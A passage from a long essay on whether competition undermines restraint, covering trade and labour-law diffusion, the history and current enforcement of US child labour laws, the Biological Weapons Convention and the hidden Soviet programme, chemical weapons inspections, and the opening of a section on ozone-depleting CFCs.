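Huberman and Meissner find that trade helped labour laws to spread. A country imitated a trading partner's laws in about 8 percent of the pair-years, and a 10 percent fall in trade costs between the two raised the chance by about half a percentage point. The effect is modest, but in a race to the bottom, lower trade costs would have reduced the chance. The effect appears in Europe but not in the Americas and Australia, which Huberman and Meissner explain by what each region sold. European countries exported specialized manufactures that depended on a few foreign markets, so a threat to close those markets was serious. Countries that exported wheat could find other buyers.

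Switzerland faced such a threat in the 1890s. During a trade war with France, its exports there fell by about 30 percent, while French exports to Switzerland fell by only 7 percent. Before the dispute ended, the Swiss agreed to ban night work by women and limit their working day to 11 hours, as France had already done. France offered Italy a side payment. In a 1904 treaty it gave Italian migrants the same benefits as French workers and reduced some duties on Italian goods, and Italy raised its labour standards in return. Huberman and Meissner estimate that such treaties increased exports between the partners by about 35 percent. That seems too much to attribute to a labour clause, and governments that were planning to trade more may have been more willing to sign one.

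When Huberman and Meissner separate the laws by cost, they find that trade affected only the cheaper ones, accident compensation and factory inspection. They estimate zero effect on limits to women's and children's work, so the Swiss case is something of an exception to their results. But their method tests for imitation between particular trading partners, so it may miss costly laws that spread through a general agreement, such as the night-work bans of 1909, which many countries introduced together.

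A more serious limitation is that the study can detect only improvement, because it records the adoption of laws and none of the 17 countries ever repealed one of the five. It misses the longer hours for Finnish and Swedish children and the fact that Bismarck never introduced a normal working day. It also counts laws regardless of how well they were enforced. Italy had one factory inspector for every 52,000 workers, compared with one for about 11,000 in Germany, so an Italian law may have protected few people. Other historians have found that many of these laws required only what most employers were already doing, in which case adopting them would have been a small sacrifice and a weak test of competitive selection.

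Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, avoid two of these problems. They study what governments did in practice about the right to form unions and bargain collectively, and look specifically for decline. Their two datasets cover 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. For each country, they identify the competitors that exported similar goods, giving more weight to those that exported more. They then select the years in which the competitors' treatment of unions worsened overall and test whether the country's own treatment worsened the following year.

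The study found no evidence of a race to the bottom, which would require a clearly positive effect. The estimated effect is 0.004 (standard error 0.025) in the first dataset and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) in the second. Because competitors influence each other, the estimates rely on the part of competitors' changes that their own politics can predict. The study also found no sign of a milder effect, in which countries fail to improve because their rivals have not.

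Earlier studies had found a race to the bottom. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi object that those studies mixed improvements with declines, so countries raising their standards together could appear to be lowering them together. They also criticize one study for using product groups so broad that an exporter of wood counted as a competitor of an exporter of steel. When they use similarly broad groups, one version of their model produces a weak positive effect, which supports their suspicion that the earlier result came from the method.

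Their study covers only competition for export markets. It leaves out governments that might weaken unions to attract foreign investment or protect their firms from imports, and companies that might cut costs in their supply chains without any change in government policy. It also covers only union rights, and the results could be different for wages, hours or safety. The method is best at detecting quick reactions to particular rivals. It compares each country with its own average and removes changes common to all countries in each five-year period, so it could miss a slow decline that affected everyone. Such a decline is plausible, since protection for workers got worse in many countries over these decades, and selection through small differences in growth would produce slow, general change.

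## Child labour in the United States

Unlike the countries that bargained over matches and working hours, the American states had a government above them. They are therefore a good test of whether an authority over the competitors solves the problem, as Assadi argues a world government would. In the early twentieth century, reformers wanted to keep children out of factories, and their opponents said that manufacturers in states with strict laws would lose business to states with looser ones. Congress passed a national limit on child labour by large majorities in 1916, but such limits remained at risk of being struck down by the courts until 1941.

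### Northern limits and southern mills

In 1900, according to the economic historian Robert Whaples, 26.1 percent of boys and 6.4 percent of girls aged 10 to 15 were in the labour force. About two-thirds of the working boys and three-quarters of the working girls were in farming. By 1930 the shares had fallen to 6.4 percent for boys and 2.9 percent for girls. *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members* (Manacorda 2003) cites an estimate that the number of working children fell from about two million in 1910 to one million in 1920. The real drop was probably smaller, because the 1910 census was taken in April and the 1920 census in January, when farms had little work.

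The fight over legislation was mainly about the minority of working children who were in factories and mines. By 1900, 24 states had a minimum age for manufacturing jobs. It was around 14 in the Northeast and the upper Midwest, while most of the South had none. The South was building a cotton industry, and children were a large part of its workforce. Schuman (2017) reports in *History of child labor in the United States* that a grown man in textiles earned $6 or $7 a week, while a child could be paid as little as $2.

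Alabama, Georgia and the two Carolinas had the weakest rules in the country. Georgia had no age limit and relied on voluntary agreements among mill owners, while the other three states set the limit at 12. In 1905 a bill in North Carolina would have raised the limit to 14 for girls and for children who could not read. It looked likely to pass because the state's leading politicians supported it. But three-quarters of the state's spinners were under 14, and the president of the Cotton Manufacturers' Association said that a limit of 14 would close every mill. The mills campaigned against the bill, and it received no votes.

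Mill owners blamed northern agitators, meaning the National Child Labor Committee, a reform group that a southern clergyman had founded in 1904. But one study of Alabama found that mills whose owners lived in the North employed twice as many children as the others. That looks like leakage, with northerners using child labour in Alabama that laws restricted in the North, although their mills may simply have been bigger.

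### Fear of the neighbouring state

Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana introduced a federal child labour bill in 1906. He argued that even if a dozen states enforced good laws, "the business man in the good state would be at a disadvantage". Ohio, for instance, had barred boys under 16 from glassmaking, but neighbouring West Virginia and Pennsylvania had not. Children who lived near a state border could cross it to work, and some reputable firms broke their own state's law to keep up with competitors.

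Children may not have been cheaper to employ. A Connecticut manufacturer who had removed 400 children from his works said that higher output and fewer accidents more than made up for the higher wages. In a 1906 survey, 63 percent of employers thought children were of no value to their industry, and only 20 percent said they wanted to employ them. The federal government's lawyers later told the Supreme Court that the belief in cheap child labour was probably mistaken, but that it had still led states to postpone or relax their laws.

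If the lawyers were right, states were mostly giving way to losses they expected but had not suffered. That is hard to believe of the southern spinning mills, whose owners filled most of the spinning jobs with children, fought hard to go on doing so, and presumably knew their own costs.

Despite competitive pressure, seventeen more states had passed minimum-age laws by 1910, bringing the total to 41, but most of these laws were modest. In 1904 the National Child Labor Committee had proposed a minimum age of 14 in factories and 16 in mines, an eight-hour day, proof of age and a ban on night work. By 1912 only four states had adopted all of these standards.

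Enforcement was even weaker than the laws. Maine had one factory inspector in 1910, and federal investigators found open violations in every state they visited. Many children had no record of their birth, so inspectors could not easily prove they were too young. In Lawrence, Massachusetts, a man offered Camella Teoli's father papers giving her age as 14, and her father bought them for $4. Two weeks after she started at the mill, a machine caught her hair and tore off part of her scalp. She testified before Congress in 1912.

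### Twenty-five years of federal attempts

Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson doubted that the Constitution allowed a federal child labour law. Wilson changed his position in 1916, an election year, after a friend on the National Child Labor Committee warned him that the Republicans would support the bill and take the credit.

The resulting Keating-Owen Act restricted child labour indirectly, by barring a factory's goods from interstate and foreign commerce if the factory had employed children under 14 in the previous thirty days. The ban also applied if children of 14 or 15 had worked there at night, more than eight hours a day or more than six days a week. The minimum age for mines was 16. The House passed the bill by 343 votes to 46 and the Senate by 52 to 12. Ten of the twelve opponents in the Senate were southern Democrats, and the other two represented Pennsylvania, where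 many children worked in the coal industry. The act covered about 150,000 of the country's two million working children, because it left out farms, street trades and businesses run from home.

Keating-Owen was in effect a domestic trade measure that gave the states a protection they could not provide for themselves. A party to the match treaty could stop poisonous matches at its own border. An American state had at best a doubtful right to turn away cloth made by children in another state. Even if it could, its manufacturers would still compete with child-made goods when they sold in other states. Unless Congress acted, a state with strict standards was therefore less able to defend them than an independent country would have been.

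Southern mill interests soon challenged the act in court. David Clark, editor of the *Southern Textile Bulletin*, had organized the cotton manufacturers against federal regulation. A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, brought the case. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the act down by five votes to four. The ABA Journal article *June 3, 1918* traces the Court's grounds to the argument of Clark's group.

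Justice William Day, writing for the majority, accepted that businesses in strict states might be at a disadvantage, but held that Congress had no power to make states use their own authority "so as to prevent possible unfair competition". The Constitution let Congress regulate commerce between the states, and in his view making cloth was not commerce. He said earlier bans had kept out goods that did harm where they arrived, such as lottery tickets and impure food, while cloth made by children was harmless in itself. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that states could run their internal affairs as they liked but had no right to send their products across state lines on their own terms. He found it absurd that Congress could use prohibition "as against strong drink but not as against the product of ruined lives".

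Congress tried again in 1919 with a 10 percent tax on businesses that employed children, similar to the tax that had driven white phosphorus matches off the American market a few years earlier. The Supreme Court struck down the child labour tax in 1922, in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture*, as an intrusion on the powers of the states.

Reformers then tried to amend the Constitution. In 1924 Congress sent the states an amendment that would have let it limit the work of anyone under 18, but the amendment never won the required approval of three-quarters of the states. Massachusetts voters rejected it by a wide margin in a referendum that year, although their state had strong labour laws and would have gained from holding southern mills to the same standard.

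Competition cannot explain that vote. *Protection versus the Self-Made Man* (Berger, 2026) describes how the opposition, which southern factory owners had largely funded at first, spread to conservative women's activists, university leaders and the archbishop of Boston. They said the amendment would take away a teenage boy's right to work and his parents' right to decide, and many of them called it communist. The amendment's age limit of 18 made the argument easier, since many people who would not send a child of 12 to a mill saw nothing wrong with a job at 17.

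President Franklin Roosevelt's administration also tried to end child labour through the codes of fair competition that industries adopted under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. The Supreme Court found that act unconstitutional too, in 1935.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 was the law that lasted. Like Keating-Owen, it barred goods from interstate commerce if children had helped make them in the previous thirty days. It raised the general minimum age to 16, and to 18 for dangerous work, when only 11 states had a limit of 16. It also created a national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, which made most children too expensive to be worth hiring.

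In *United States v. Darby* (1941), a test case about the wages and hours of workers at a Georgia lumber business, the Supreme Court upheld the act and overruled *Hammer*. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that Congress could stop interstate commerce from becoming "the instrument of competition" for goods made under substandard conditions. Congress had condemned that kind of competition as "unfair", and Day had used the same word in 1918 when he ruled that Congress had no power to act against it.

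From 1916 on, the federal government wanted to end this competition and had the votes to do so. It failed for two decades because judges read the Constitution as reserving to each state the right to compete in this way, and the mills that profited could go to court to defend that right. An authority above the competitors solves the problem only if it has power over the practice, and competitors who benefit from the practice will try to deny it that power.

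### Did the laws do the work?

Most child labour had already disappeared by the time the federal law against it was secure. The Fair Labor Standards Act covered only about 51,000 of the 850,000 children working in 1938, or about 6 percent. If federal law came too late to explain the decline, the remaining possible explanations are state laws and the economy.

*State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling 1999) is the best-known study of the state laws. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an occupation fell by over 75 percent between 1880 and 1930, and Moehling used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to test whether minimum ages for factory work contributed to the fall. To separate the laws' effect from changes that were happening anyway, she took differences three times, between years, between children below the age limit and those just above it, and between states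 with and without a law.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group of states sets a minimum working age of 14. The share of 13-year-olds at work there then falls by 6 percentage points and the share of 14-year-olds by 4, a difference of 2 points. In states without the law, suppose the shares fall by 5 and 4 points, a difference of 1. The law's estimated effect is then 2 − 1 = 1 point of the 6-point fall among 13-year-olds.

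Moehling found that the age limits had "relatively little effect". Whaples summarizes her results as linking the laws to at most a small fraction of the long decline in child labour. Work among 13-year-olds fell in states that adopted a limit of 14, but it also fell among 13-year-olds whom no law covered. Whaples suggests that states where child labour was already disappearing may have been the most willing to ban it, which would make the laws largely symbolic.

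Her data end in 1910, when enforcement was still poor. Manacorda used the 1920 census, taken after a decade in which states had tightened their laws. His sample has 44,402 children aged 10 to 16 who lived with both parents. Almost none below their state's legal working age worked, and the share working began to climb just after that age. The climb steepened by about 4 percentage points per year of age in states with a limit of 12, and by about twice that where the limit was 14. The result was much the same when he compared siblings in the same household, so richer or more protective families in strict states cannot explain it. The laws affected paid work outside the home but made little or no difference to work on the family farm.

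Parents of underage workers had a reason to lie to the census taker, and such lies would make the laws look more effective than they were. Manacorda answers that teenagers above the age limit worked more in the stricter states, a pattern that lying about younger children would not produce, but he admits that this does not rule out false reporting. The federal tax was also in force in January 1920 and used the same age of 14 for factories, so it may explain part of what he found in states with that limit.

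In *Regulating Child Labor*, Russo and Feigenbaum (2020) used complete census records from 1880 to 1930, whereas earlier work had used samples. They found that child labour laws and compulsory schooling together had large effects. These effects were concentrated in cities, especially the largest, and among children whose parents were immigrants or worked in manufacturing and textiles. The results were mixed for both white and Black rural children.

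These findings conflict less than they seem to. Factory laws could not help children who worked on farms, as most working children did. The laws seem to have started reducing child labour after about 1910, in the cities and industries they were written for, while the larger decline had other causes.

Most economic historians consider rising income the most important cause of the decline in child labour. In families with working children, the children brought in an average of 23 percent of the family's income in 1917–19, and parents could give that up only when they earned more themselves. Schooling also became a better investment. In a recruiting flyer, one mill told poor parents that a child could become a teacher and earn $35 a month during the school term, or learn to weave and earn $40 a month all year. As skilled jobs multiplied, such offers became less attractive. New machines took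 over some of the children's tasks and required more skill for others, and immigrants provided plenty of unskilled adult labour.

The economic explanation makes child labour a weaker case of restraint than its reputation suggests. Employing children became less advantageous over most of the period, so the 1938 law banned a practice that fewer and fewer employers wanted. Some advantage remained, however. When labour was scarce during the Second World War, many states temporarily lowered their age limits and the federal government relaxed its own rules. The number of workers under 18 rose from one million at the start of the 1940s to nearly three million in 1944. Many were older teenagers, but the increase suggests that the law had still been keeping some employers from hiring children.

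### Enforcement today

About 2.8 million children work in the United States, mostly in shops, restaurants and hotels, according to *As Violations of Child Labor Laws Climb, What More Can Be Done*, a 2026 article from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most of this work is legal. Federal rules generally allow children to work from age 14, in factories from 16 and in mines from 18, and limit the hours of those under 16.

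The federal Department of Labor publishes yearly counts of the violations it finds. The 2025 figures come from Legis1, which summarizes a report by the Congressional Research Service.

| Fiscal year | Cases with violations | Children employed illegally |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 542 | 1,012 |
| 2019 | 858 | 3,073 |
| 2023 | 955 | 5,792 |
| 2024 | 736 | 4,030 |
| 2025 | 976 | over 5,200 |

These figures count the violations that inspectors found, so they depend on how hard the inspectors looked. GAO's *Child Labor* (2026) found that most violations involved children working longer or later than the law permits. The number of children found in prohibited hazardous jobs has not followed the same trend: it was 355 in 2015, 688 in 2022 and 365 in 2024.

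Penalties rose from $15.2 million in 2024 to $37.2 million in 2025, or from about $3,800 to about $7,000 per child. Detection is the weaker part of enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOL Child Labor Work Strained as Violations Rose, Report Says* (2025), the Labor Department's auditors found that a shortage of resources, language barriers and differences between state and federal law had hampered its investigators between 2019 and 2023. The department closed fewer wage-and-hour cases overall in 2025 than in 2024.

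Several states have loosened their own rules. In 2023 Arkansas stopped requiring work permits for children under 16, and Iowa let 14- and 15-year-olds work later in the evening than federal law allows. Supporters of such laws say that teenagers gain experience and earn their own money, that parents should decide without having to ask an official, and that employers are short of staff. Critics answer that permits and limits on hours keep young workers safe and in school. Many states also strengthened their standards in 2023 and 2024 after press reports of widespread violations, before others resumed loosening theirs (Mast, 2026, *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026*).

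This looks quite different from the old competition between mill states, because a restaurant in Iowa does not compete for diners with one in Massachusetts. A state therefore wins few customers from its neighbours by letting teenagers work later. Federal law also still binds most employers, whatever their state permits. In the opinion article *Child Labor Violations Are on the Rise*, Goodman (2026) argues that states are loosening their rules because federal enforcement has become lax. If she is right, the federal minimum protects children less than its text suggests, and state rules and inspectors matter most where federal inspectors rarely visit.

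## Biological weapons

Unlike American mill owners, the United States and the Soviet Union had no common government that could set one rule for both, and each thought it might have to fight the other. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then built the largest known biological weapons programme and hid most of it for nearly twenty years.

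### The Geneva Protocol

After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war, but they did not agree to stop making or storing them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others also declared that they would be bound only towards countries that had joined, and would be free to reply in kind if an enemy broke the rule. In practice this made the protocol a promise not to use such weapons first, enforced mainly by the threat of retaliation.

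That threat protected only countries that could retaliate. European armies held large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. But Italy had gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, although both countries had joined the protocol. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used germ weapons in China. The United States had also signed, but did not ratify until 1975.

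### What Nixon gave up

In 1969 President Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for the review that led to the American renunciation, as summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show. That October the staff of the president's National Security Council set out the options in a secret ten-page paper.

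The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Commanders could not predict their effects or confine them to a target. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. Biological weapons were also a poor deterrent, because it would take too long to recognize an attack, reply to it and wait for the reply to take effect. The staff saw a possible advantage only in using non-lethal versions first, against an unprepared country that had no means of escalating.

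Keeping a full capability would have meant expanding the existing programme, and the staff called the political consequences unacceptable. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons, which the United States could support only by limiting itself to defensive research. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed keeping the full capability.

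Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons regardless of what other countries did. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the American programme to defence but allowed research into offensive methods that defenders needed to understand. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971–72.

In the same memorandum, Nixon kept chemical weapons. The army had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and some officials thought it needed them to deter a Soviet gas attack in Europe, so Nixon promised only not to use them first. He exempted tear gas and herbicides from that promise. American troops were using tear gas in Vietnam, where, according to the staff paper, it helped them kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. Nixon's concessions thus depended closely on how useful his officials thought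 each weapon was.

This is strong evidence that the United States gave up little by its restraint, or at least that the people who chose it expected to give up little. They could have been wrong, since the staff admitted they knew little about other countries' programmes, and the Joint Chiefs were not persuaded. The judgement also depended on the United States having nuclear weapons. A country without them might have valued a cheap weapon of mass killing more highly, and the staff thought almost any industrial nation could make one. That gave the United States a further reason to want a general ban.

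### A treaty without inspectors

Earlier negotiations had treated chemical and biological weapons together. Britain's draft separated them, which made agreement easier because no country had to give up a chemical arsenal. The Soviet Union opposed the separation until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping and transferring biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

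Leitenberg points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers removed a ban on research and a right to on-site inspection from the British draft. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Because the treaty provided for no inspectors, other countries were unlikely to catch a government that cheated, so it had little reason to fear a penalty or that others would cheat in response. Such a treaty can bind only governments that see almost nothing to gain by breaking it, as American officials did and Soviet officials did not.

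### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. It grew to 40–50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Leitenberg reports that at least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production if the leadership expected a major war. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* describes the programme's capabilities as far beyond those of any other known programme.

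Most of this work had a civilian front. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, only five of the sites were openly military. The others worked under the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of agriculture and health, and Biopreparat, which presented itself as a pharmaceutical business. The cover was plausible because the treaty permits vaccine work and defensive research, which need many of the same buildings, equipment and people. Scientists later detected illegal emissions of an ozone-destroying gas by measuring the air, but outsiders have no comparable way to detect work inside a closed laboratory.

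The Soviet leaders' reasons for doing this are harder to establish. They may have thought the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they had him report that a secret offensive programme was continuing, without the knowledge of other agencies. The White House and the CIA learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, argue that a false belief about American production may have led to the massive expansion of one Soviet weapon.

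If so, the Soviet expansion was partly a response to a rival that had already stopped, and inspections could have shown Soviet leaders that it had. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained date from 1986 to 1992 and contain no reference to the American messages. Fear also cannot explain why the Soviet Union started its programme in 1928, when no other country had one. Soviet intelligence later spent two decades failing to find an American programme, but this did not lead anyone to close the Soviet one.

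Ambition and institutional interest probably explain more. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a programme driven by the new biotechnologies of the 1970s. A small group of senior scientists, generals and arms industry officials with careers and budgets to protect kept it going.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders first heard of the deaths that October, from a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts how American analysts then went back over their satellite images and intercepts from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called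 Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. They concluded that the site had accidentally released anthrax into the air.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States, and he called the account "completely plausible". The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

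His doubts were reasonable at the time. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators, including Meselson, found no good evidence for that charge. The Soviet Union had been falsely accusing the United States of germ warfare since 1949. Outsiders could not reliably tell whether an accusation was true, because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners and the Soviet government refused to let investigators in.

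Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), maps where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, and animals had died further along the same line. The zone matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Meselson now agreed that the anthrax had come from Compound 19, but he estimated that the amount released was small enough that it might have come from defensive research. American weapons specialists thought the release must have been far larger, and a senior Soviet defector said that the site had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

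It had taken thirteen years to settle the cause of one accident, and investigators gained access only after the Soviet Union ended. Some Russian officials never accepted the result. In 1998 a general in the defence ministry said he had compared three explanations by computer and that the most likely was a plot to discredit the institute.

### Defectors and an admission

The West learned the size of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, followed in 1992. Wampler and Blanton judge that American accusations in the 1980s, which many people had thought extreme, understated the problem.

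*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents Kremlin papers on how officials reacted to Pasechnik's defection. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging a little information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier claim that the country had no such weapons, and the foreign ministry withdrew the proposal. The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still using a script that read "We have no biological weapons."

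Soviet officials also deceived one another. A memo of 15 May 1990 gave the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a very selective history of the programme. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's earlier role unclear, while Leitenberg is certain that he knew the programme was illegal and denied it anyway. Both agree that he had been told something by then. Over the following year, British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times without success.

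The penalty for being caught was therefore also small. President George H. W. Bush did not mention the programme when he met Gorbachev in December 1989, weeks after Pasechnik's defection. The two leaders had Germany's future to discuss, and Gorbachev was losing his grip on power. The two Western governments protested privately. They had more to gain from Gorbachev's cooperation on nuclear weapons and Europe than from punishing him, and the Soviet officials who ran the programme may well have counted on that.

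Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true, and he said so publicly in May. He banned the programme by decree but left the same military officials in their posts. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological sites. Talks on arranging the visits lasted from 1993 to 1996 and failed.

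American and European aid achieved more than protests did. It paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and the visits that came with it convinced Western governments that the conversion was real. The defence ministry did not accept such a deal, and its three main sites were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote. Russia has since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union made biological weapons. *Russia Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, still reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia dismantled.

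### What the American restraint cost

Those who doubt that societies can resist competitive pressure can fairly say that the Biological Weapons Convention failed its most important test. The Soviet Union, which wrote the treaty with the United States, began violating it at once on an enormous scale, and the United States could neither prove this nor stop it. On this reading, a promise between military rivals is worth little unless each can check that the other is keeping it.

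The United States has kept its commitment to give up biological weapons for 57 years, with no known military loss. The best evidence that it has done so is that Soviet intelligence, which had every reason to expose an American programme, never located one. This is not conclusive, since Western intelligence also missed much of the Soviet programme, but no American insider has come forward to reveal a secret programme, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for the Soviet one.

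The lack of a military loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the superpowers never fought and nobody knows what the Soviet weapons would have done in a war. The weapons' delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so they mainly threatened NATO's forces and civilians in Europe. America's allies therefore bore much of the risk of its restraint, although the American nuclear arsenal gave Soviet leaders a strong reason not to attack them.

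The United States resisted one competitive pressure, the fear of falling behind. Throughout the 1980s, the Reagan administration believed, and repeatedly said, that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. This gave the United States a reason to resume its offensive biological weapons programme, but it expanded only defensive research. By contrast, it resumed producing chemical weapons in 1987 after an eighteen-year pause, citing the Soviet arsenal.

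That contrast supports the view that low military value made the biological restraint possible. If the weapons offered little advantage, the American decision is a poor counterexample to the claim that competition wins. The treaty probably still had some effect. Once the United States had signed, anyone who wanted to restart the programme would have had to break the law and hide it from an inquisitive press and Congress, an obstacle Soviet officials did not face.

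South Africa, which belonged to the treaty, and Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified it, also ran secret programmes in the 1980s. Iraq's case suggests that inspection can work if it is intrusive enough. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had powers that no country would have accepted voluntarily, and in 1995 they forced Iraq to admit to an offensive programme. Still, few countries are known to have attempted such a programme. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the current talks, credits the treaty with a major part in preventing the weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared, though the weapons' unreliability must also be part of the reason.

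### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

Governments were much more cautious about chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, requires each party to declare its weapons and destroy them under inspection. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague and also visit ordinary chemical factories. A party may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another country, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The convention also bans supplying certain industrial chemicals to countries that have not joined.

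Under this system eight countries destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Armies had spent decades preparing to fight with these weapons, so giving them up was a larger sacrifice than Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. But they gave them up after the Cold War, when the main reason for keeping them had gone.

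Inspectors can count only the weapons that a government declares or that they find themselves. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators later held its air force responsible for another nerve gas attack, in April 2017, and for several attacks with chlorine, which any country can buy for water treatment. The victims, like the Ethiopians attacked by Italy in 1935, could not retaliate with chemical weapons. In 2021 the other parties to the convention imposed a light punishment by suspending Syria's voting rights.

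Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole declared stockpile of chemical weapons. In March 2018, attackers used a Russian-developed nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions in July 2026 on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the 2024 death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

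Chemical weapons inspections have been good at removing arsenals but have done little to prevent small, deniable attacks. They still achieve far more than the biological treaty can, partly because the weapons differ. A chemical arsenal fills warehouses that inspectors can count, while a biological programme can look like a vaccine institute until someone orders production.

### Talks on verification

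The biological treaty now has 189 parties but still no inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). In the 1990s governments began negotiating a binding protocol to add one. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The objection had some merit, since Biopreparat's sites had been built to pass as civilian. But inspections with even a modest chance of exposing violations would have been an improvement, because without them the chance was almost zero.

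Governments did not seriously return to the subject until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group covers seven topics, including verification, and decides by consensus, so any government can block the result. By the end of its session in August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of a draft report, but the agreed paragraphs lapse if the report as a whole is not adopted.

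The remaining disputes are long-standing. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as especially contested. Many developing countries want easier access to materials and technology, in effect in exchange for accepting stricter rules, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

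The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all the parties will take up its report in 2027. Even if agreed, the draft would refer verification to another working group rather than start inspections, and the delegates have yet to settle whether that group may discuss binding arrangements.

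## Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also has no inspectors, but it has worked far better than the biological treaty. Its parties have phased out 99.5 percent of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations office. Some factories broke the rules, and scientists traced much of the illegal gas to one region by measuring the air on islands hundreds of kilometres away.

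### What CFCs did for industry and to ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A team at General Motors developed them around 1928 for refrigerators. Until then, refrigerators had used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when they leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and cost little to make. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. By the late 1980s the world was making about a million tonnes a year.

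Because CFCs are so stable, they last for decades in the air and drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Ultraviolet light breaks up the CFC and frees a chlorine atom, which starts a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

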